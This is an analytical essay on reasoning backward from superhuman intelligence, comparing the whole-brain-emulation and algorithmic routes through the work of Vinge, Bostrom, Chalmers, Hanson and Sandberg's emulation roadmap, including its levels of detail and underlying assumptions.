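# Reasoning Backward from Superhuman Intelligence: What Brain Emulation and Direct AI Each Require

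## What it means to reason backward from superhuman intelligence

Superintelligence, or superhuman intelligence, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Reasoning backward from it means imagining a working superintelligence and asking which capabilities must exist before it can, then asking the same about each of those capabilities until the answers are things that laboratories can do now or are trying to do. People who want to judge whether and when superintelligence could exist mostly reason forward instead, by extending the curve of a quantity that is already growing, such as the computing power that a dollar buys.

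The argument depends on how one describes the end state. Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity and social skills. This definition concerns only performance, so it leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and whether it runs on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things that no individual can but perform well below a single person in many fields. For example, Bostrom points out that one cannot hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

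### Routes and requirements

A route is a set of capabilities that together would suffice to reach the end state. A requirement is a capability that a given route cannot do without. Together they form a tree, here in a much simplified version:

- Superintelligence is reachable if at least one route is complete:
  - emulation, meaning software that reproduces the internal causal workings of a particular brain. It requires a sufficiently detailed scan, *and* a way to turn the scan into a model, *and* a computer able to run the model, *and* some step from human level to above it;
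  - the algorithmic route, meaning designed or learned algorithms that copy no particular brain. It requires enough computing power, *and* algorithms that learn and reason at least as well as people do, *and* again a step beyond human level;
  - any other route, with its own list.

In symbols, with $E$ for the end state, $a_1, a_2, \dots$ for the requirements of one route and $b_1, b_2, \dots$ for those of another:

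$$E \Leftarrow (a_1 \wedge a_2 \wedge \dots) \vee (b_1 \wedge b_2 \wedge \dots) \vee \dots$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and" and $\vee$ means "or". The arrow points only one way because nobody can show that the list of routes is complete. Having everything in one bracket is therefore sufficient for the end state. A capability is necessary only if it appears in every bracket, including those nobody has thought of yet, and most claims that superintelligence "needs" something do not come close to meeting that condition.

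An engineer in 1850 who wanted to build a heavier-than-air flying machine, for example, could have studied birds and worked backward to a list of requirements: a wing light enough to beat, muscles or an engine to beat it several times a second, and joints to twist it on every stroke. This is a fair list of what copying a bird requires, but not of what flight requires. George Cayley had sketched a craft with a fixed wing and a separate means of propulsion in 1799, and the wings of the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 did not beat at all. The fixed-wing route had requirements that no bird meets, including a propeller and a petrol engine with enough power for its weight. The requirements common to both routes are fairly abstract: lift to match the weight, thrust to overcome drag, and some means of control.

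The most common mistake in arguments about superintelligence is to treat a supposed requirement of copying the brain as a requirement of intelligence. One example is the argument that nobody can build a machine that thinks because nobody understands how the brain produces thought. Even copying the brain may not require that understanding, since the case for emulation assumes that one can reproduce a brain from its parts without understanding the whole. The conclusion could still be true, but it needs a separate argument that the algorithmic route also depends on understanding the brain.

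People also make the opposite mistake of treating one requirement as if it were sufficient. Whales and dolphins have much larger cortices than humans but lack human-level language, so Bostrom concluded in 1998 that a large cortex is "not sufficient for human intelligence". He likewise treated computing power as one requirement for superintelligence, alongside software. His 2014 article in The Conversation, *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, includes an extreme example. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, meets the software requirement in theory, because its code would produce a superintelligent agent if somebody could run it. But nobody can, because it needs a physically impossible amount of computing power.

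The comparison with flight breaks down in one respect. Birds proved that flight was possible, but human brains prove only that human-level intelligence is possible. Even that proof is limited. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), Bostrom grants in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) that evolution shows that human-level intelligence is possible, but he finds it unclear how much this tells us about the effort required.

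### How the list of routes took shape

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave an early list of four means to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that their users count as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge saw having several means as "another reason for having confidence" that one of them would work. This argument relies on the "or" in the tree, and it is sound as far as it goes, since adding a route can never make the end state less likely.

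How much an extra route adds depends on whether it can succeed when the others fail. Vinge wrote that his first three means depend largely on better computer hardware, and a note in an annotated copy of his essay extends this, indirectly, to the biological one, so all four share a requirement. Some researchers at the time suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If they were right, the machines of the early 1990s might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and Vinge thought the event might then never come. A single fact about neurons could therefore block several routes at once, which means the four give much less assurance than four independent routes would.

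Bostrom's 1998 paper breaks a route to superhuman intelligence into its requirements. Hardware and software are both necessary, but any of several approaches could supply the software. At one extreme he put CYC, a knowledge base to which a team had been adding facts and rules by hand for over a decade. At the other he put systems that learn as a child does. For a learning system modelled on the brain, he listed powerful hardware, appropriate learning rules, an adequate initial architecture and a rich flow of sensory input. He thought the cameras and microphones of the 1990s could already supply the input, but he called the initial architecture "a more serious problem". Sorting requirements this way is a large part of the value of reasoning backward, because it directs attention to the ones that are still missing.

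Emulation has no separate place on Vinge's list, and Bostrom mentioned it only in a 2005 postscript, as an extreme version of learning from the brain. Three years later, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) treated it fully in *Whole Brain Emulation*, dividing the route into scanning, translation and simulation, each with a list of smaller capabilities. They also separated requirements from milestones. A complete simulation of a single cell, for example, is "strictly not necessary" for emulating a brain, though it would be a good test of large simulations. A forecaster who counted it as a requirement would make the route look longer than it is. They identified scale separation as an assumption that the whole route depends on. It holds that at some level of detail, the brain's behaviour stops depending on the finer detail below. If no such level exists, emulation is infeasible, but the algorithmic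 route remains open.

### Why five routes became two

Bostrom's 2014 book describes five routes to superhuman intelligence: artificial intelligence, whole-brain emulation, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces, and networks and organisations. Most later discussion concerns the first two. The reasons for setting aside the other three differ, and some are stronger than others.

Biological enhancement has the strongest case for working at all. *SRG 4* (2014), Grace's next post in the series, reports that the book predicts modest gains from measures such as better nutrition and much larger ones from genetics. Iterated embryo selection, which fits many rounds of selection into a single human generation, might help to produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. But Bostrom argued in The Conversation that the limits of information processing are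 far higher in machines than in any biological cortex, however enhanced. He expected smarter people to build such machines sooner because they would make faster progress in computer science, so on this view enhancement would mostly speed up other routes.

The authors disagree most about brain-computer interfaces. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence, through interfaces and networks, was very likely "a much easier road" than pure AI, because in humans the hardest development problems are already solved. Bostrom judged interfaces unlikely to yield superintelligence. Implants carry serious health risks, and they have to compete with eyes, ears and hands, which already move information in and out of the brain rather well. A faster connection might not help much if the brain is the slow part. One person also couldn't simply download another's knowledge, since each brain represents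 concepts in its own way. These objections apply to wiring a person to a machine to create a superhuman intellect, but they have less force against Vinge's looser idea of people and computers working as a team.

That idea belongs with networks and organisations, which improve as communication gets better and incentives line up. Bostrom's 1998 definition had ruled out existing organisations, but the book allowed that a large connected system might one day qualify. Two readers in Grace's group disagreed about this in the comments on *SRG 4*. One argued that a team of people with better and better narrow AI has no upper limit to its intelligence. The other replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. If the reply is right, as it seems to be for intelligence far above human level, the network route's main requirement comes from the algorithmic route. A comment in the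 same thread bluntly rejects Vinge's and Bostrom's argument that having many routes justifies greater confidence: "There aren't really many paths, and they are not independent."

In the diagram in *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a 2014 guide to the book, AI and emulation can each lead to fully realised superintelligence. Biological enhancement may lead to a weak form, and both it and networks can contribute to AI and emulation. This is a judgement about how far each route can go, and nobody has proved that the discarded routes fail. AI and emulation have never had equal standing. Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed researchers on which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. In Grace's account, whole-brain emulation got 0 per cent among the hundred most cited authors in AI, against 46 per cent among participants at conferences on artificial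 general intelligence.

### What the method can deliver

Backward reasoning is most useful for producing a list of things to watch, and on the emulation route there may be little else to go by. Grace observed that technology usually progresses smoothly, but that emulation would amount to "stealing" a technology instead of designing it. She compared it to a civilisation that keeps advanced nanotechnology in a locked box nearby. Its neighbours could get steadily better at picking locks but still have no nanotechnology until they opened the box. Similarly, someone who tracked only the ability of machines would see no sign that emulation was getting closer while microscopes and brain models improved. Paul Christiano, another participant, answered that there is a continuum between copying a brain in detail and learning useful principles from it, so some of the benefit should arrive early. That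 weakens the case for a sudden jump, but the list is still useful for tracking progress.

The method also tests possibility. If every requirement on one route is attainable, so is the end state, and anyone who claims it is impossible has to show that every route fails. The method does not show when the end state will arrive. Bostrom trusted Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, for about fifteen years ahead. Beyond that, he wrote, one has to look directly at what is physically feasible, and such studies show at best what will happen if people want it to, not when. To get dates, these writers added assumptions about the pace of progress. Vinge took his range of 2005 to 2030 largely from the trend in hardware. Bostrom combined Moore's law with what he called "a wild guess" of fifteen years for the neuroscience. In 2008 he added that he had only outlined a case for early arrival,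 and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below one half. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed combining their requirements with scenarios of progress in scanning and computing to find the earliest point at which the resources for an emulation would exist.

Forward methods do carry information about timing, which forecasters need. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models drafted and people directed and revised. It finds that trends in computing and the regular gains from larger AI systems have real predictive value. It also finds that the field has no stock of resolved forecasts against which to calibrate new ones. The report advises planners to use forecasts as scenarios and to set observable triggers for reassessment, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their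 own. Such a trigger serves much the same purpose as an item on a backward list, although nobody has to show that it is a requirement.

### Falsifiable design

The requirements for a technology that does not exist are easier to list than to check. In *Falsifiable design*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo (2007) complained that futurists judged proposals for such technology mainly by their consistency with known physics. He thought this test was far too weak outside computer science and the simplest physics. Working engineers instead wanted a description from which they could build the device today, which no proposal of this kind can give.

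Szabo's middle way starts from patent law, which requires a patent to describe an invention well enough for another engineer in the field to build it without a research project. He relaxed this standard for theoretical technologies. Their descriptions need only make a research project possible, with experiments that would lead to a working invention if they succeed and show that the design probably cannot work if they fail. The designers should therefore list the assumptions that no laboratory has tested, map the uncertainties, and design experiments to reduce them. Szabo called this "falsifiable design" and held that a proposal without it deserves no weight in any important decision.

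Szabo wanted more testing in less predictable fields. Orbital mechanics is predictable enough for calculation to settle whether a trajectory is feasible, while chemistry and biology are full of surprises. He classed ideas that nobody can test without further breakthroughs as entertaining science fiction, whatever made them hard to test. That seems too strict for a question about distant possibilities, where an untestable idea may simply show what is still unknown. It is more reasonable as a rule for spending money, which was his main concern.

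Sandberg and Bostrom adopted the demand for emulation and set out to list the main uncertainties and experiments to reduce them. They could do this because emulation has a well-defined goal. For artificial intelligence, they wrote in 2008, "we do not have any clear metric of how far we are from success". The emulation branch of the tree is therefore much more detailed than the algorithmic branch, but this doesn't show that emulation is nearer. An engineer in 1850 could have specified a pigeon much more exactly than an aeroplane, even though an aeroplane was easier to build.

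## The first step back: from superhuman to human-level machines

Most versions of the argument begin by splitting superhuman intelligence into a machine about as capable as a person and something that amplifies it. Vinge wrote that if people can build a machine equal to a human, there is little doubt that they can build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards. Whether they can depends on what "more intelligent" means and on how they built the first machine. His claim is least obvious when the first machine is a copied brain.

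### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book describes three forms of superintelligence, which *Superintelligence 5*, the next post in Grace's reading group, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best on tasks that divide into parts.
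- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot.

Emulation leads quite directly to speed and collective superintelligence. A faithful emulation is exactly as clever as its original, but it is software, so a faster computer makes it think faster and its owner can copy it. Neither speed nor copying produces quality superintelligence. Vinge called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of living as a dog. He clearly doubted it, though he allowed that a cleverly rewired dog mind might do better.

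Quality of intelligence is separate from speed, because a person who can carry out a procedure may not be able to find it, even by working faster. The reading-group thread *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* includes the question of whether a quality superintelligence is just a very fast human, since a person can slowly carry out the steps of any computation. But somebody has to supply those steps, and a person who follows them may reach the right answer without understanding it.

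The algorithmic route could yield all three forms, because designed or learned software can also run fast and in many copies, and it need not share the human brain's architecture. Whether speed and numbers are enough depends on the definition of superintelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as greater intelligence. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), instead compares superintelligence with large organisations of humans. By the report's standard, one fast emulation would fall short, but a large enough group of them might qualify.

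*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), which models firms made up of people and AI, calls an AI "supercompetent" if it is more competent than every human in every productive domain, and "supercooperative" if output per member rises without limit as an all-AI firm grows. A faithful emulation can never be supercompetent, because its original is just as good. Emulations could be supercooperative only if human-like minds can coordinate that well. Copying might help, since duplicates of one mind could start with the same goals.

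### A thousand copies at ten times human speed

In a calendar year, 1,000 copies of one good researcher, each running at 10 times human speed, do 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 person-years of work. An institute with 10,000 human researchers does as much, but each copy can also follow a single line of thought for ten subjective years in that time. The 1,000 fast copies also need less memory than 10,000 copies at human speed. As AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains, doubling an emulation's speed roughly doubles the computing it needs but leaves its memory about the same.

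How much sooner a project finishes depends on the project. Suppose it needs $D$ person-years of thinking that divides freely among many minds, $L$ years of thinking that one mind has to do in sequence, and $F$ years of waiting for things that happen at their own pace, such as the growth of cell cultures. If none of these overlap, $N$ copies at speed $s$ finish in

$$T = \frac{D}{Ns} + \frac{L}{s} + F.$$

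With $D = 2{,}000$, $L = 20$ and $F = 5$, a team of 100 people needs 20 + 20 + 5 = 45 years, and the thousand copies need 0.2 + 2 + 5 = 7.2 years. The copies supply a hundred times as much labour per year but finish in about a sixth of the time. Another thousand copies would save only about five weeks, while running the existing ones twice as fast would save just over a year. The total cannot fall below five years unless the project can do without the experiments.

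Speed helps more than extra workers when work is hard to divide. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a person sped up tenfold finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. A human team's advantage over a fast individual is its variety of knowledge and approach, and copies of one person start with very little of that. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) accepted that this lack of variety could put families of copies at a disadvantage in creative trades.

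Adding more researchers to a group may bring little extra progress, even if the group is varied. PhilGoetz, a commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, compared four lists of significant advances with the number of scientists. He found that advances per scientist had fallen by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and concluded that adding more scientists now accomplishes almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One of them, who worked on graphene, said each of his experiments had to be far more complicated than the last. He also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. PhilGoetz had not posted his data, and a list of "significant" advances may have about the same number of entries however much science people do. His conclusion looks too strong, but the replies also imply that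 extra researchers bring diminishing returns.

The 10,000 person-years of work also produce no insight beyond the original researcher's reach. Nobody knows how far that reach extends, because no human has had centuries to think. Hanson suspected that emulations might go mad, or gradually lose the ability to learn, after a few hundred or a thousand subjective years.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers gives a careful version of the step from human to superhuman. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

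1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each line of the argument is conditional on there being no "defeaters", which are disasters, lack of motivation, deliberate prevention or anything else that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. Chalmers supported the first premise with the prospect of emulation and an argument from evolution.

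The second premise depends on how people first produce AI. Chalmers claims that they will use an *extendible* method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, since better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. He doubts that emulation is extendible for a similar reason. Better scans and models bring an emulation closer to its original, but once the match is good enough, further improvement adds no intelligence. The New Atlantis reported that in a talk at a Singularity Summit he denied outright that emulation is extendible. In the paper, he says more cautiously that it is "not obviously extendible" and will not suffice for AI+ on its own.

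Learning systems look more promising because the method does not aim to copy a human brain. Their builders can improve the learning algorithm or run the learning process for longer. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, while the computing needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year. Scaling laws, which relate computing to performance, have predicted the gains well over a limited range, although some have broken down. Learning has been extendible so far, but that doesn't show that it will remain so above the level of the best humans. Chalmers considered whether humans are at a limit of intelligence, or at a local peak with no easy path upwards. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had reached an upper bound so recently.

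He left open the possibility that emulation could still lead to superhuman intelligence. The second premise holds if a method that people cannot extend soon leads to one that they can. Somebody might edit emulated brains to make them more intelligent, as with Vinge's rewired dog. This would be much easier to attempt in software than by surgery, since an experimenter can alter a copy and restore the backup if the change fails. But improving a brain requires more than copying it, because people who can copy one without understanding it may be able to improve it only by trial and error.

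The other reply is that fast, numerous emulated researchers could build AI+ by a different method sooner than biological humans could. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a related proposal to run AI safety researchers faster instead of making them more productive. Bostrom likewise held that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but could eventually lead to one another. This second reply seems better, but accepting it means conceding much of Chalmers's point, because the superintelligence would then come from the algorithmic route.

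The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above its starting level. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He answered that small differences in design ability, such as that between Turing and an average person, seem to have large effects. This is suggestive, but it doesn't measure the returns.

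### Hanson's economy of emulations

Hanson makes the main case that speed and copying could transform the world without any smarter mind. In his 1994 article, he supposes that human-level AI is harder to achieve than emulation. He compares making an "upload", his word then for an emulation, to porting a program to a new computer. Copies of a trained worker need no childhood or schooling. If a contract lawyer will copy herself whenever the copies could earn enough for a life worth living, wages for contract lawyers soon fall close to that minimum, and a large share of contract lawyers may be copies of her. In his later book *The Age of Em*, Hanson calls emulations "ems" and describes an employer training one em for a job and copying it a million times.

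*Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson's short account of the same world, explains why its economy would grow so fast. Factories can now make machines much faster than anyone can raise and train skilled workers, so each extra machine adds less. In a textbook model where capital earns a third of income, doubling the machines alone raises output by 26 per cent, while doubling both machines and workers doubles it. Because factories could produce ems as fast as machines, Hanson concluded that the economy might double in a month, a week or even less, compared with about fifteen years now. Monthly doubling would multiply output by 4,096 in a year. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson expects this economy to need only a few hundred to a thousand human originals.

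Hanson also appeals to history. By his figures, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years among foragers, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era. The growth rate therefore rose by factors of 250 and about 67, and another increase in that range would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months. Two transitions are very little to extrapolate from, so the argument depends mostly on the economics. The rapid phase requires plentiful natural resources, which Hanson expects to last for some time. It also requires ems to be useful at high speed, yet he noted in a 1994 article that most physical processes would at first suit human speeds and that people learn most jobs by working with others. An Econlib reviewer accepts the technology for the sake of argument but still writes that Hanson's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous".

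An economy like this would plausibly be a collective superintelligence, although none of its members would be smarter than the smartest person scanned. Estimates of when machines could transform the economy therefore don't need to assume quality superintelligence, though a mind would still need it to understand things that no human can.

### Skipping the human level

A human-level machine is a natural halfway point on the emulation route because a faithful copy has all of a person's abilities at once, whereas learned systems acquire theirs unevenly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Yet the best model on ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, was right only 50.1 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent for people, according to a United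 Nations University summary. Such gaps can narrow quickly. The same summary reports that the success rate of AI agents on one set of computer tasks rose from about 12 to 66.3 per cent. More recently, Genewein and colleagues cite AI systems that produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and translated 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks.

It is hard to say when systems like these reach human level. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls human level "neither a neutral target nor a single threshold". *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools to provide a fixed standard. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny that human intelligence is general at all. They argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess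 only by human standards, since an ordinary program can beat him. They want the field to aim for systems that can learn to exceed people at anything important, and to judge those systems by how quickly they learn.

Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk object that a brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have little of each and can handle only a small fraction of possible problems. That answer is convincing about what people can do in practice. In any case, the algorithmic route can bypass the human profile of abilities as long as that profile is one of many, which Hassabis and Musk can accept.

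But an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains must at least match them in those domains. "Human level or greater" is therefore a requirement by definition, and since Chalmers defines AI this way, his argument survives. However, there may never be a machine that roughly equals a person in every domain and then needs amplifying. By the time an uneven system reaches human level in its weakest important domain, it may be far ahead in the others, and the wait between AI and AI+ could shrink to nothing.

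Chalmers also noted that the climb to superintelligence could start from a self-amplifying ability, such as programming, in a system that is otherwise well below human level. The system would have to build successors that are better at programming, and large enough gains in programming would have to improve the other abilities people care about. He was unsure whether anything less intelligent than a human could do this. The link between abilities is also uncertain, since a system could become a superb programmer without getting better at settling wars.

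Emulation still needs a scan, a model and a computer, and the algorithmic route still needs computing power. The rest of the two lists of requirements becomes:

- emulation: either many fast copies, for speed or collective superintelligence, *or*, for quality superintelligence, a way to improve the emulated mind or a completed algorithmic route;
- the algorithmic route: a method that remains extendible above human level, *and* performance far above human level in virtually all domains, in whatever order they come.

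The algorithmic route no longer has a separate step from human to superhuman, so when superintelligence arrives may depend on the domain that lags longest. Goldfeder and colleagues cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is much easier for computers than locomotion, which evolution refined in us because our survival depended on it. Physical skill is therefore likely to lag, but it would delay superintelligence only if it counts as part of an intellect.

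## What whole-brain emulation requires and assumes

Emulation needs a scan, a model and a computer, each of which breaks down into smaller capabilities. Which capabilities are needed depends on assumptions about how brains work. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap starts by defining emulation, then lists both the capabilities and the assumptions.

### Emulation and simulation

A simulation reproduces what a system does. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of what it does, at a chosen level of detail. More formally, suppose that a brain has a state $x$, receives inputs $I$ and produces outputs $O$, with

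$$x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

A model with state $X$ and dynamics $F$ simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, for the same inputs and a matching starting state. It emulates the brain if $F$ is also the same as the brain's dynamics $f$, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

The difference shows when a model is tested on something new. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent one, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would recall the memory or report that it had none.

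No model of a brain is likely to satisfy the strict definition for long. Even three neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences at the start soon lead to different outputs. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that meets this standard does something the original might have done, though not necessarily what the original does.

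### Scanning, translation and simulation

In the roadmap, scanning collects data from a brain, translation turns the data into a model that can run, and simulation runs it.

| Capability | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Scanning | Preserving the brain; handling the pieces; imaging the whole volume, finely enough, with the properties that affect function |
| Translation | Correcting distortion, noise and gaps in the images; tracing cells; identifying cell types and synapses; estimating their parameters; storing the inventory; writing a mathematical model and efficient software |
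| Simulation | Memory; communication between processors; processing power; a simulated or robotic body; an environment |

Companies invest in faster computers to meet commercial demand, whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. Much less money goes into handling huge numbers of brain slices or working out a synapse's properties from its image, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought these specialised capabilities needed the most support.

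Sandberg and Bostrom concentrated on scanning methods that destroy the brain, which looked much easier than scanning a living one. These methods can work only if memories and personality survive when all brain activity stops. People have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped, which suggests that both survive. A copy might lose its memories from just before the scan, but Sandberg and Bostrom thought it very unlikely that an emulation would need the brain's momentary activity. If it did, most of the scanning methods they considered would be useless.

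### A ladder of success

Sandberg and Bostrom ranked possible achievements by how much of a brain they reproduce:

1. a parts list of everything at some size scale, and a complete scan of a brain;
2. a database that combines the two;
3. a functional emulation, which produces basic brain activity such as the slow waves of sleep;
4. a species-generic emulation, with the full human range of behaviour and ability to learn;
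5. an individual emulation, which resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* describes a sixth level of emulation, which covers filling a person's social role, having conscious experience, and being the same person as the original. The paper mostly sets this level aside because its criteria are poorly understood and hard to test.

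The workforce of copied researchers that Hanson and others imagine would require emulations on the fifth rung. An emulation on the fourth rung could learn any human trade but might need years of schooling first, even if it went through them quickly. News reports about brain simulations often ignore these distinctions. In 2009, some claimed that a new simulation matched a cat's brainpower. A post on a New Atlantis blog objected that the simulation's makers could easily have simplified the neurons further, simulated more of them with the same computing power, and called the result "human-scale". The number of neurons in a model does not establish that it has reached even the third rung.

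### Eleven levels of detail

An emulation could represent a brain in more or less detail. The roadmap uses a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at a workshop in Oxford in 2007:

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Modules that process information, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
| 3 | Populations of neurons, by their average activity |
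| 4 | Spiking neurons and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes |
| 9 | Where those complexes lie within the cell |
| 10 | The random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions |

Coarse levels require more understanding of the brain, while fine levels require more data and computing power. Building a model at level 1 requires knowing what each part of the brain computes, which is close to solving the algorithmic route's problem. At level 10 the basic mechanics are well understood, but the model needs the position of every molecule. The middle levels require a fair amount of understanding, data and computing power, including a good account of how cell membranes behave.

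In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Two were more optimistic about coarser models. Another two thought that the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9, even if later ones could manage with level 4 or 5. The consensus was that the middle levels require scanning at a resolution of 5×5×50 nanometres, because the thinnest axons and the necks of synaptic spines can be 50 nanometres across or less. A human brain contains about $10^{21}$ blocks of that size. The poll is weak evidence, since it records the guesses of a small group who had come to discuss emulation, but the roadmap's later estimates focus on the levels they chose.

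### The assumptions and what would refute them

Sandberg and Bostrom's first assumption is computability, which means that a computer can calculate everything the brain does that affects behaviour. A mental ability that no computer could reproduce, even in principle, would refute it. Repeated failures of emulation with no other explanation would also count against it. Noise limits how much precision a brain can use, which answers the common objection that brains are analogue. Recordings of the brain's electrical fields commonly vary by millivolts against background noise of tens of microvolts, a ratio of about 100 to 1, which seven binary digits can represent. If the brain relied on quantum effects, an ordinary computer could in principle calculate them but might take impossibly long. The evidence suggests that it doesn't, since by one estimate quantum states in neurons break down about ten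 orders of magnitude faster than neurons operate.

The next assumption is scale separation, meaning that a system's large-scale behaviour can be predicted without tracking every small-scale detail. One can predict how a laser's light grows and decays without following every atom, but a turbulent fluid lacks scale separation because small eddies affect large ones. In the brain, separation might occur at synapses, if a simple rule for each synapse's effect on signals could replace its detailed chemistry. But stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so small causes can have large effects. Researchers can test the assumption by modelling a small, well-studied system such as the retina at several levels of detail. If each added level changes how the model functions, separation has not yet occurred.

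In practice, the result of such a test may be a matter of degree rather than a yes or no. Linssen and Koene (2025) point out in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that errors grow gradually as modellers divide a neuron into fewer compartments, and that there is no established rule for how many are enough. They propose judging an emulation by how well it matches the original person on a broad set of skills. A copy that falls slightly short might be good enough for an employer but unacceptable to someone who hopes to survive as the copy.

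Whole-brain emulation also assumes that researchers can understand the components at the chosen level well enough to model them, and that a practical computer can run the result. The first assumption would fail if neurons or synapses that researchers had measured thoroughly still behaved in ways their models could not predict, even allowing for noise. In 2008, researchers knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators, which are chemicals that change how neurons respond. Sandberg and Bostrom expected researchers to find about 50 more transmitters over the next 20 years. The second assumption would fail if scale separation occurred only at a level too fine for any practical computer to simulate.

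These assumptions have to hold at the same level of detail. For some level $L$, the route needs

$$\exists L:\ \text{separates}(L) \wedge \text{can scan}(L) \wedge \text{can model}(L) \wedge \text{can run}(L).$$

Whole-brain emulation requires a model that is detailed enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour and that a computer can run. A level 4 model would not be detailed enough if that behaviour depends on proteins. An atomic model certainly would be, but it would not help if nobody could run it.

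Brain-centredness is the assumption that an emulation needs the brain and some parts of the body, but not the whole body. It would be false if an accurate brain model kept behaving incorrectly until modellers added much more of the body. Such a failure would probably make emulation harder but not impossible. For example, the spinal cord seems to do some learning of its own, but it has only about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain, so including it would add little work.

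The last assumption, which Sandberg and Bostrom call "non-organicism", is that people can emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. Emulation would require a database of the brain's parts and its update rules, the local rules by which neurons and synapses change. For example, if synchronised oscillations help the brain to combine concepts, a correct model of the neurons will produce the oscillations whether or not anyone knows what they are for. The assumption would be false if researchers with a complete database and correct update rules still could not build a working model without knowing what the circuits compute.

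However, they concede that "brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Researchers need theories to determine which data are relevant, and they need to know something about higher-level behaviour to test whether a model works. They are therefore claiming that emulation needs much less than a full understanding of the brain, which is more plausible than claiming that it needs none. But the need for some understanding makes progress towards emulation harder to forecast, because extra money can buy microscopes and computers more easily than it can produce understanding.

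### Are brains layered like computers?

In *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, Schulman (2009) attacks the analogy of the mind as software and the brain as hardware, which often makes emulation seem natural. A computer has layers, from the windows on its screen down through programs and machine instructions to transistors. Engineers designed each layer so that people can understand how it behaves without looking at the layers above or below. Schulman complains that people who apply the analogy to the brain rarely justify it by how computers work.

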